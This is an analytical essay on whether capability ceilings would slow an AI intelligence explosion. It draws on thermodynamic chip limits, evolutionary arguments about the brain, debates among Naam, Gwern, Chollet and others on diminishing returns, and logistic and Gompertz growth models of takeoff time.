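Forethought's chip estimate rests on firmer ground. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one known value. The number of possible states of the memory has halved, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory lost. The minimum energy is

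E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum in proportion, but on Earth that saves nothing overall, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

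To convert erasures into operations, Forethought considers an operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one. This erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more, so Forethought assumes ten erasures per operation. One joule could then power 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

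Ten erasures is very few, since an ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains roughly 300 logic gates, and most of them take in two bits and put out one, so each loses about a bit. Reliability takes still more energy, because random thermal motion flips a switch with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the switch in place. For one error in 10¹⁵ operations, E has to be about 35 kT, or 50 times Landauer's minimum, and ordinary chips turn that energy into heat every time they switch. With both corrections, an operation uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and the room for improvement drops from a factor of three million to about 2,000. This estimate leaves out the energy needed to move data around the chip, which is often more than the arithmetic uses.

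Forethought also quotes an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the present way of making chips has room for a 200-fold improvement. So two or three orders of magnitude seem fairly safe to assume, while six would take a kind of computer that nobody has built. A reversible computer might go past six, because Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, and a reversible computer would avoid these by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Such machines release less heat the more slowly they run, so saving energy would mean giving up speed.

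The figure for making more chips depends on how much energy the chips could get. Forethought estimates that AI used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, so its share could grow a hundredfold and still be under a third. Solar power on Earth might also raise the world's energy supply 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Today's solar panels could not reach this limit even if they covered all land and sea, because 3,000 times today's energy use is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. But even a thousandth of the limit would be a 300-fold increase. The Sun's total output is billions of times larger than the sunlight that reaches Earth. Physicists know that output well, so the last line of the table is the most certain, though it is also the least relevant to the next few decades.

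Software is therefore the largest of the possible gains on Earth, and also the least certain. If software adds only five orders of magnitude, better chips three and more chips another three, the total is 11 instead of 23, which would still multiply today's effective compute by a hundred billion.

### Ceilings far below the physical ones

A distant physical limit doesn't guarantee that a system will get anywhere near it. A self-improving system stops at the lowest ceiling that it cannot find a way past, and Ord lists six places where that ceiling might be:

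- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that favoured its opponent, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
- Intelligence per unit of resource. With the best possible hardware and algorithms, a system confined to our solar system would have one star to draw on, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy. Expansion to other stars would be slow.
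- The type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than something else that ran on the same computer.
- Training data. The available data says little about some subjects, especially skills that people can't put into words and knowledge that depends on context.
- Defects of the starting system. The first AI in the sequence may have limitations that stop progress before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

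According to the chip estimates, a company that could make only today's kind of chip would hit a ceiling after a 200-fold improvement, although Landauer's limit might permit a factor of three million. Removing that ceiling would require inventing a better kind of chip.

Something similar could happen with algorithms. A system that was very good at making neural networks run faster, but never searched for a different approach, would stop improving once it could make them no faster. The takeoff would pause until people, or an AI with a different background, found a better approach, which Chalmers calls hill-leaping. Ord warns that an explosion might stop well before the limits of intelligence itself, and that two explosions with different starting points might stop at different levels.

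The data ceiling is more controversial. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* holds that an AI trained on human thoughts will reproduce human biases, and sums this up as "humans in produces humans out." The standard counterexample is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, by playing against itself, and surpassed all human players within days. But a finished game of Go has a definite winner, which gave the program clear feedback. Ord points out that much recent progress in AI also relies on training with answers that a computer can check. Where no such check exists, performance might level off, and he doubts that even unlimited effective compute would let current designs surpass people in everything.

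The evidence of acceleration at Anthropic doesn't settle this, because METR found the doubled pace on tasks with clear answers, where a shortage of checkable answers would not show up. The possibility of such a shortage is also a reason to be careful about measuring progress by effective compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures forecasters call it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as one number that determines what a system can do. If ability also depends on having the right data and feedback, twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute might produce a system far above humans in mathematics but about level with them in diplomacy.

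### Did evolution stop near the top?

None of this rules out a ceiling just above human ability. The main argument against one is that human intelligence came from evolution, and there is no reason to expect evolution to have stopped near the maximum. Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* lists biological constraints that a machine would escape. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, about four million times slower than signals can travel in a machine. A brain can't quickly carry out a computation that takes more than about a hundred steps in sequence. Brain size is limited because the skull has to fit through the birth canal, whereas a computer can be as large as a building. People can barely inspect or edit their own mental processes.

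These are good reasons to think that machines can be faster and larger than brains. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, adds that humans are presumably just the first life on Earth intelligent enough for science and engineering, not the most intelligent form of life possible. If intelligence rose gradually over millions of years, we would expect the first species to do science to be only a little more intelligent than science requires. Science is also only a few hundred years old, too short a time for evolution to have made people much better at it.

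The ceiling on intelligence could be far above the human level even if the cleverest people who ever lived were not very far above everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that differences between people are weak evidence of what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Evolution can't give one person a complex new mental organ. An adaptation that needs ten genes, each carried by half the population, would come together in only about one person in a thousand, too rarely for selection to favour it. No human genius had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky was answering François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, who wrote in 2017 that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve proportionally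 exceptional things.

Yudkowsky also asks why the same argument would not apply to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzee is not far above the others and has never built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon. This is a fair test of Chollet's reasoning, which would have led a chimpanzee to the wrong answer. But it can't show that humans are far below the ceiling, because a species at the ceiling could truthfully make the same comparison with the animals below it.

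The serious objection comes from evolution. Intelligence made humans the dominant species, so natural selection should have kept raising it for as long as more of it helped. Brains have stopped growing, so more intelligence must have stopped helping. Some people who make this argument add that certain disorders seem to be more common among people with very high IQs, as one would expect if the brain were already near its limits.

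However, selection stops enlarging the brain when the drawbacks of a little more brain equal the benefits, even if those benefits are still large. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, and large heads make birth dangerous. A bigger brain could have been much more intelligent and still not have been worth the extra food to a hunter-gatherer. Selection also depends on the benefit to the individual's own genes. Someone who invented a better trap helped feed the neighbours as well, and they could copy it without having larger brains themselves. An AI company faces quite different trade-offs and can keep most of what it gains, so it has reason to keep increasing intelligence long after evolution would have stopped. As for the disorders, Yudkowsky would expect unusually clever chimpanzees to have them too, since any organism is more likely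 to break down outside its normal range.

Yudkowsky goes further. Brain size among human ancestors roughly tripled over about three million years, and he infers that the returns to a larger brain were increasing, probably because the brain's "software" was improving. The growth does show that the most advantageous brain size kept increasing. But this could also have happened if meat and cooking made calories easier to get, even if each addition to the brain helped less than the last.

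The objection from evolution has some force against the software estimate. Because the brain used so much energy, selection strongly favored getting as much as possible out of every operation. A shortage of food can explain why brains are small, but it does not easily explain wasteful algorithms. Blind search may well have missed much better algorithms, and no ancestor had to learn calculus. Still, the estimate places four to ten orders of magnitude of improvement beyond the brain in software, where one would expect evolution to have left the least room.

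Even if evolution found the best possible learning algorithm, and chips can at best match the brain's energy use per operation, a data centre drawing a gigawatt could do as much computation as 50 million brains, which run on about 20 watts each. It could run as one system or many, and pass signals between its parts far faster than nerves or speech can. A ceiling just above human ability would have to come from something other than a shortage of computing power, such as the data, the design of the first system, or the problems themselves.

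## Whether more intelligence keeps paying off above the human level

A data centre with the computing power of 50 million brains could still only draw at tic-tac-toe against a careful ten-year-old. Intelligence above the human level helps only on tasks where the best humans fall well short of what is possible, so the reply's second premise depends on there being such tasks as well as spare computing power. If such tasks were rare, AI could have vast resources and still do little better than people at most things.

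### Tasks whose own ceiling is low

Checkers is far more complex than noughts and crosses, with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved by computer that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. But the best human player, Marion Tinsley, had come close to perfect play long before that. He was champion for many years and lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. A perfect program would have drawn most of its games with Tinsley, however fast it ran.

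Matrix multiplication is a more useful example, because neural networks spend most of their computation on it. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns by the standard method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to share work between the entries of the answer, which lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 2024, researchers had lowered it to about 2.371. The answer has n² entries, so the exponent can't go below 2. Many researchers expected that 2 was achievable, and it is the "ideal" in the title of Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024).

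They were wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November an AI-generated proof that no method can do better (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). The exponents alone imply the following for tables with a million rows and columns.

| Method | Exponent | Operations for n = 1,000,000 | Gain over the line above |
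|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 10¹⁸ | |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 14-fold |
| Best human-era method | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 430-fold |
| Best possible | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 5-fold |

People had already gained a factor of about 6,000, and no amount of intelligence can add more than another factor of five. If the exponent had been 2, as expected, the remaining gain would have been a factor of 168. So a ceiling can be much closer than the experts on a task believe, and in this case nobody could have known that until someone proved it.

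The fivefold figure describes theory better than practice, though, because an exponent leaves out constant factors. The methods with exponents near 2.371 have constant factors so large that nobody uses them. Practical programs mostly use the standard method, and sometimes Strassen's. The November proof also gives a minimum for every size of table. For a million rows, the minimum is about 1.6 × 10¹³ multiplications or divisions, and the standard method takes 60,000 times as many. Some of that gap may be impossible to close, but the proof doesn't rule out large practical gains. An AI could also avoid the limit by finding a way to learn that needs fewer or smaller multiplications.

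### How much room mathematics had

People had made little progress on proving where that ceiling lies. Before November, the best lower bounds were only fixed multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², which cannot show that the exponent is above 2. Even when a task has a low ceiling, finding that ceiling can be a task with plenty of room for improvement above human ability.

The rest of mathematics also had plenty of room for improvement above the human level. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers. AI systems, or people with heavy help from AI, resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four. People had resolved about 1% of the open problems in the top 300 each year, so the latest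 six months amount to more than 25 years of progress at that rate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.

Binder found that AI resolved half of the top ten problems, and that the rate was roughly the same all the way down the list. If AI were only slightly better than people, one might expect it to resolve neglected problems but not famous ones. Counterexamples, which are often quicker to find than general proofs, made up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the problems that people had resolved over the previous decade, so a special knack for counterexamples doesn't explain the results.

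The clearest gain in these numbers is in speed. People were already solving such problems slowly, and might eventually have solved many of these. They can also follow at least some of the new ideas once they have seen them. Within weeks of OpenAI's matrix method, several mathematicians had proved the result in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026) had written an account of it in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. So the results don't prove that AI can have ideas no human could ever have had. That hardly matters for takeoff, since a system that does in six months the research that would take people 25 years is already far ahead of them.

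Mathematics also shows no sign of running out of open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an October release for which OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 of them. OpenAI reported results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions, or about 6% of the list. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. More effort can solve harder problems. Binder puts the cost of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, at $2.7 million, about 24,000 times the average for nine other problems. Nobody knows whether the remaining 94% of the list needs a more intelligent system or only a more expensive attempt.

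Other fields may not have as much room for improvement as mathematics, where researchers need no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. Most of medicine, business and politics lacks these advantages. The mathematical results also have little immediate use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications, but thinks that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematical progress eventually advances science and technology. It has often done so, but slowly.

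### Naam's square law and Gwern's replies

Some problems get harder so fast as they grow that extra thinking achieves very little. Computational complexity theory studies this growth. If the work needed rises as the square of a problem's size, a trillion times more computing power can handle a problem a million times larger. If the work doubles with every item added to the problem, the same extra computing power can handle only 40 more items.

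The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued against an intelligence explosion by comparing the design of minds to the simulation of molecules. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the computing required grows with the square of the problem's size. If designing minds scales the same way, Naam argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern Branwen quotes and answers this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

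One way to get the 70% is to assume that the difficulty of designing a mind is the square of its ability, and that the difficulty a designer can manage is proportional to the designer's own ability. If a designer of ability 1 can manage a difficulty of 1, a designer of ability 2 can manage 2, and builds a mind of ability √2, or 1.41, which is 71% of its own. But then a human team of ability 1 could never have built an AI of ability 2, because that has a difficulty of 4. If the team did build it, the team can manage a difficulty of 4, and the AI, being twice as able, can manage 8. Its successor then has an ability of √8, or 2.83, which is 41% higher than its own. Gwern's simpler objection to the 70% is that an AI could always copy itself, and the copy would have 100% of its ability.

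With the numbers corrected, the square law still produces a ceiling. The next systems reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4 without getting there. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway, and in this model that is right. But the height of the ceiling depends heavily on how steep the difficulty is. If difficulty is ability to the power q, and the first AI is again twice as able as its makers, the ceiling is

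K = 2^(q/(q − 1)).

The ceiling is 2.8 times the human team's ability for q = 3, 4 times for q = 2, and 2,048 times for q = 1.1. With q = 1.1, the tenth AI in the series is already more than 100 times as able as the team. Any q below about 1.18 puts the ceiling above 100 times. So even if Naam is right that there can be no runaway, there can still be a takeoff if q is low enough, though nobody has measured q.

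In the model, every generation also has the same resources, which is Gwern's main objection. A designer can use more computers or take longer. Under the square law, each doubling of ability then takes twice the resources of the previous one. Seven doublings would raise ability 128-fold, and the seventh would take 64 times the resources of the first. Chip factories and power stations can grow by that much, and computing on Earth is nowhere near its limits.

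Gwern adds that complexity theory mostly describes the work needed to find exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Every known exact method becomes impractically slow on large enough cases, but by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Go is at least as hard in theory, and machines play it far better than people do.

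Approximation often makes a hard problem manageable by getting close to the best possible solution, which leaves little to gain. If the best route found today is within 0.05% of the shortest possible, no future machine can shorten it by more than 0.05%. Approximation is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks hard problems will stop AI, but it doesn't help to show that more intelligence pays off.

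Constant factors, such as speed, are a better reason to expect large differences between people and machines. Complexity theory describes how work grows as a problem gets larger, not how fast a particular machine does it. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a designer who works a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times larger in the same time. If the work doubles with each added item, the same speedup allows only about ten more items.

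Gwern's last reply is that small advantages can have large consequences. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, was rated 3,358, and the world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2,882. According to the rating formula, Komodo would score about 94% of the points against Carlsen at his peak. If there were no draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can make a fortune, and a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second.

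These are all contests, in which a slightly better performance can win the whole prize. By contrast, a delivery company whose routes are 0.05% shorter saves only about 0.05% of its fuel. Small gains matter in self-improvement because they compound. A programmer who finds one can keep it and add the next, and enough of them could make software a hundred times more efficient. Whether an AI can keep finding them is an empirical question. Naam has since turned to empirical evidence, and in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

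### Chollet's case that intelligence itself tops out

François Chollet has long doubted the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he predicted that a self-improving AI's intelligence would soon stagnate. In tweets in March 2026, he argued that intelligence itself has a limit, which would apply to every task. He thinks of intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, and wrote that people wrongly imagine it as something like height, which could increase forever. He compared raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", where further improvement is marginal once the ball is nearly round.

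This follows from how Chollet defines intelligence. *ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize's page about the benchmark he created, describes intelligence as how efficiently someone acquires skills on unknown tasks. If you could learn a new game perfectly from the fewest examples that contain the necessary information, you would have reached the limit. Chollet grants that clever people aren't quite there yet. He also grants that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but says people can get most of these from external tools.

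In an essay on the blog Noahpinion that Asia Times reprinted in 2026, the economist Noah Smith takes seriously the idea that more intelligence may not keep paying off above the human level. He had suggested something similar a year earlier. Smith writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao will sound like a fairly smart normal person when the subject is where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody could be much better at choosing lunch. Smith also quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking to Anthropic's Fable 5 for an hour and then to your ten smartest friends. Sosin thinks the machine will seem smarter, but he also thinks superintelligence has turned out to be "kind of incremental".

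Conversation is a poor test, though. A person who can't tell a good proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a bad one won't learn from an hour's chat which of two systems could find a good one. Sosin's test works best for abilities that people can already judge, and people are likely to be close to the ceiling in those.

Chollet's limit on how efficiently a system can learn doesn't limit how much it can learn in total. Even if people already learn as much as possible from each example, a machine with the same efficiency that studies a million times as many examples, and remembers them all, will know far more. Whether this gives the machine an advantage depends on whether tools and teamwork let people keep up. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet's 2017 essay, published by MIRI, contains some evidence that they don't. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people,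 who discussed their moves in an online forum, voted on them, and had four chess masters to guide them. Yudkowsky argues that brains can exchange very little through speech, so a thousand of them don't add up to one much better brain. One game isn't much evidence, and voting is a bad way to choose a chess move, but scientists who work in large groups will recognise the communication problem.

Smith disagrees with Chollet for a similar reason. He suspects that many things in the world follow "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain to a colleague. Language may be an example. Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules of conversation and made little progress, and then language models learned to converse without anyone finding the rules. If materials or economies work the same way, a machine that can hold the whole pattern at once may do what no group of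 people could.

Smith describes other gains that need no extra intelligence. You can copy an AI onto as many chips as you can buy. It could also watch thousands of workers at once and learn tricks that none of them could write down. For example, the German company Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors for chip factories, but no single employee knows how the company does it, because the skill is spread over many people. An AI that collected such skills could spread them to other factories quickly.

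Animal species provide evidence about diminishing returns over a wider range of intelligence. Gwern points out that a mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly but hardly seems 284 times as clever. A cat has 760 million neurons and a human 86 billion, or 113 times as many. Each additional neuron probably added less than the one before, but the last hundredfold increase still made enough difference for humans to fly to the Moon. The comparison is not entirely fair to Chollet, because much of the human lead comes from language and from knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of years. AI systems start with that knowledge, so they can't gain the same advantage from it again.

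### What no one can predict

On some tasks, performance is limited because the outcome is partly random. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that many real tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid. They think people are already near the limit on many such tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

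A biased coin shows how this works. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time and you have to call each flip. If you know the bias, you always call heads and are right 73% of the time, which no one can improve on. If you don't know it, you can estimate it with a rule that goes back to Laplace. After M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 146 heads and 54 tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 72.8% chance that the next flip lands heads. A child can calculate this with a pencil, and it is already the ceiling, so a superintelligence could not predict the flip any better from the same data.

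Now suppose the sequence runs heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, and so on. Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, so someone who relies on it always calls tails, is right two-thirds of the time, and sees the misses as bad luck. Anyone who sees the pattern is right every time. Yudkowsky uses both sequences in his reply to Chollet to show that some ways of learning are more general than others. They also raise a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a forecaster can't tell from a record of mistakes how many were unavoidable. Election forecasting is probably much like the biased coin, but only a better forecaster could show that it isn't.

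Chaos limits prediction even where nothing is random, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If an error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only 20 days. A better theory of the weather can't slow the growth of these errors, so beyond a certain point more intelligence won't improve the forecast without far better instruments.

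*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, combines this with an argument about data. A person with an IQ of 150 who grows up in the rainforest will be very good at identifying plants but won't discover quantum physics. Similarly, once AI has learned what people have written down, it needs new facts, which come from slow experiments. The easy discoveries are gone, and each new drug takes more research than the last. The writer therefore expects progress to level off around present human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". AI would then be something like a very intelligent person who remembers everything people have ever learned.

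The 2026 results in mathematics count against part of this. The proofs weren't in any book, so an AI can add a great deal to human knowledge by reasoning alone, at least where it can check its own answers. The argument about experiments still holds, because reasoning can't show whether an untested drug damages the liver if existing knowledge doesn't settle the question. But the need for experiments doesn't limit AI to the human level, since an AI that chose its experiments better and learned more from each would still move ahead of people, though perhaps not quickly. "Give or take a magnitude" also allows for a system ten times as able as people, which is enough to worry those who defend the weaker version of the singularity hypothesis.

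Controlling events also doesn't always require predicting them. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A roof keeps out rain that nobody could forecast a month ahead, and a warehouse robot that sees badly can do its job if someone puts barcodes on the floor. Strategists can often choose plans that work whatever their opponents do. This has limits, since some opponents will notice the plan and respond.

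### The tasks that matter for takeoff

Self-improvement depends on AI research, which Ord also treats as the ability each system needs to build a better successor. A low ceiling on choosing restaurants therefore can't slow a takeoff. The gap that matters is between the best human AI research and the best possible AI research.

Much of that work is coding and mathematics, where machines can check many of their own answers and already outperform people in some respects. Some of it is like matrix multiplication, where people have already found most of what theory allows. Some is like drug discovery, because nobody can tell how well a new training method works on a large scale without trying it.

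The overall room for improvement could still be small. A post on the Princeton CITP blog compares designing machines to playing chess. For more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line while computing power and algorithm quality grew exponentially. If a machine's design skill depends on its intelligence in the same way, its intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. After a time T, intelligence is then roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. The author finds this very plausible for machine design but admits no one can be sure.

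Evidence from chess can't settle whether more intelligence keeps helping above the human level, partly because the same progress looks linear in ratings and exponential in the odds of winning, and nobody knows which measure is more like skill at designing machines. Chess also has fixed rules, whereas an AI researcher who has nearly exhausted one approach can look for another.

If AI can surpass humans by enough at AI research, low ceilings on other tasks affect what a takeoff leads to more than whether it happens. A system that did a year of a laboratory's research in a day would have reached S as defined by research output, even if it forecast elections no better than a good team of people. Its power over human affairs would depend on what it could do with the research and how often it needed to predict what people would do.

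## How much time a ceiling adds on the way up

Suppose that AI research leaves room for systems a hundred times as able as the best humans, and well beyond that. The reply still depends on its third premise, that a ceiling slows progress only slightly until a system is close to it. Simple growth curves help test this premise. The figures that follow are illustrations, because nobody has measured the ceiling on AI ability or the law by which ability grows, and most of the curves come from biology.

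Let f(A) be the rate at which ability grows at level A, which in Bostrom's equation is effort divided by resistance. The formula for the length of a takeoff, which Ord also uses, then becomes

T = ∫ dA / f(A), for A from H to S.

The time AI takes to reach a given level of intelligence, S, is the sum of the times it takes to make each small gain along the way. Each of those times is the size of the gain divided by the rate of progress at that level. A ceiling above S therefore delays AI's arrival at S only if it slows progress at levels below S.

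### The logistic curve

With no ceiling and a constant percentage rate of growth, f(A) = gA, where g is a constant. Growing from 1 to 100 takes 6.64 doublings. Each doubling takes 0.69 units of time, where one unit is 1/g, so the whole climb takes 4.61 units. If ability doubles every year, one unit is 1.44 years and the climb takes 6.6 years.

The simplest way to add a ceiling is to multiply the growth rate by the fraction of the room that remains:

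dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K).

This is the logistic equation, which Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the nineteenth century for populations that run short of food or space. Tsoularis (2001), in *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models*, lists later uses that include yeast, Peruvian anchovies and the spread of new products through a market. Far below K the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. At K the bracket is zero and growth stops. The time from H to S has an exact formula:

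T = (1/g) × [ln(S/H) + ln((K − H)/(K − S))].

The first logarithm, 4.61, is the time the climb would take without a ceiling, and the second is the time the ceiling adds. With K = 1,000, the ceiling adds 0.10, for a total of 4.71. That is about 2% more, or eight weeks if ability starts out doubling every year. With K = 200, twice the threshold, the total is 5.29, so the ceiling adds about one doubling time. With K = 110, the total is 6.99, and three-quarters of the delay comes in the last doubling, from 50 to 100.

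With a ceiling of K = 101, climbing from 1 to 100 takes 9.21 units of time, twice as long as with no ceiling. The logistic curve is symmetrical, so getting from half the ceiling to 100 takes as long as getting from 1 to half the ceiling. The step from 99 to 100 alone takes 0.70, as long as the first doubling from 1 to 2.

A system never reaches K, because the second logarithm grows without bound as the gap closes. Under a ceiling of 1,000, a system reaches 990 after 11.5 units of time and 999 after 13.8, and each further tenfold cut in the gap takes another 2.3. Takeoff ends at 4.71 units, so this later approach to the ceiling doesn't lengthen it.

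On the logistic curve the third premise is true, and even a ceiling only ten times the threshold makes almost no difference. A critic who accepts this curve has to argue that the ceiling K is less than about twice the threshold S, or find another reason to expect a slow takeoff.

### Ceilings that act early

There is no strong reason to accept the logistic, though. The mathematician Alfred Lotka derived it by expanding a general growth law, in which growth is zero when A is zero, as a power series and keeping only the first two terms. This makes the logistic the simplest curve with a ceiling. But that approximation is most reliable when A is small, and the ceiling has its largest effect when A is near K.

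The logistic also grows fastest at exactly half the ceiling, whatever the growth rate. According to Tsoularis, a researcher called Blumberg saw this as the curve's main limitation and proposed raising the bracket to a power. Squaring it gives

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)².

Squaring the bracket makes the ceiling slow growth much more when a system is close to it. At 100 under a ceiling of 110, the bracket is 1/11, so the logistic system grows at 1/11 of the rate it would have without a ceiling, and the squared version grows at 1/121 of that rate. The climb to 100 takes 17.0 time units in the squared version, compared with 6.99 in the logistic one.

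A third curve, named after the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, slows down from the start. Its growth rate is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left to climb:

dA/dt = αA ln(K/A).

With K = 1,000 there are three orders of magnitude between the human level and the ceiling. By the time ability reaches 10 the growth rate has fallen by a third, and at 100 it is down to a third of its starting value. If the curve starts at the same growth rate as the others, which requires α = g/ln(K/H), the first tenfold gain takes 2.80 and the second takes 4.79. The total is 7.59, compared with 4.71 for the logistic. (Setting α equal to g would be a mistake. The Gompertz system would then start nearly seven times faster than the others and reach 100 in 1.10, as if the ceiling had helped.)

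| Ceiling, K | Logistic | Squared bracket | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.71 | 4.82 | 7.59 |
| 200 | 5.29 | 6.29 | 10.8 |
| 110 | 6.99 | 17.0 | 18.3 |
| 101 | 9.21 | 109 | 28.3 |

The table gives the time to grow from 1 to 100, in units of 1/g. All the systems start at the same growth rate to within 2%. Squaring the bracket changes the time very little when the ceiling is distant, but enormously when it is close. The Gompertz ceiling adds 65% to the time even when it is ten times the threshold.

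Raising the Gompertz ceiling reduces the delay only slowly. With the ceiling at a million times the human level, the climb still takes 5.60. With room for twelve orders of magnitude above the human level, the size of Forethought's estimate for software, it takes 5.04, or 9% longer than with no ceiling. The Gompertz ceiling would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times the human level for the delay to be as small as with a logistic ceiling at 1,000 times.

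At the other extreme, a ceiling has no effect until a system hits it. *Practical parameter identifiability and handling of censored data with Bayesian inference*, a paper on models of tumour growth, describes a family of curves from the Gompertz through the logistic to exponential growth that stops at the limit. In that last case, growing to 100 takes 4.61 units of time even if the ceiling is at 101.

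Which of these curves best describes AI depends on what slows progress. A company that doubles its computing power every year until it runs out of electricity would follow something like the capped curve. But if there is a finite list of tricks for improving software, each trick multiplies efficiency by the same amount, and a team of fixed size finds them at a rate proportional to the number still undiscovered, then efficiency follows a Gompertz curve exactly. The team finds fewer tricks each year from the beginning, because every discovery leaves fewer to find.

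Some real growth follows the Gompertz curve. In *Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth*, Gunnarsson, Kim and colleagues (2024) grew tiny tumours from three patients' colon cancers and found that this curve described their growth over five days well. But other tumour studies favour other curves, which led Gunnarsson and colleagues to conclude that the best choice depends on the context. Biologists can grow and measure tumours by the thousand and still haven't settled on one curve for them, so nobody should be confident about the curve for AI.

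So the third premise is true of some ceilings and false of others of the same height. Someone who says a ceiling at 1,000 is too far away to matter is assuming that the slowdown comes late.

### Reading a ceiling off a graph

Fitting curves to past AI progress may not settle the matter. METR had concluded that the time horizon of AI models was growing exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the same data, METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. They found that the curve's bend, the point where growth stops speeding up, had passed on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve bends at half its ceiling, so this fit put the ceiling at only twice the level of June 2025.

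*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the next leading model broke away from the curve. Alexander accepts that every exponential flattens eventually, but argues that this need not happen just when someone analyses it. For instance, forecasters predicted year after year that solar power installations would level off, but installations kept growing.

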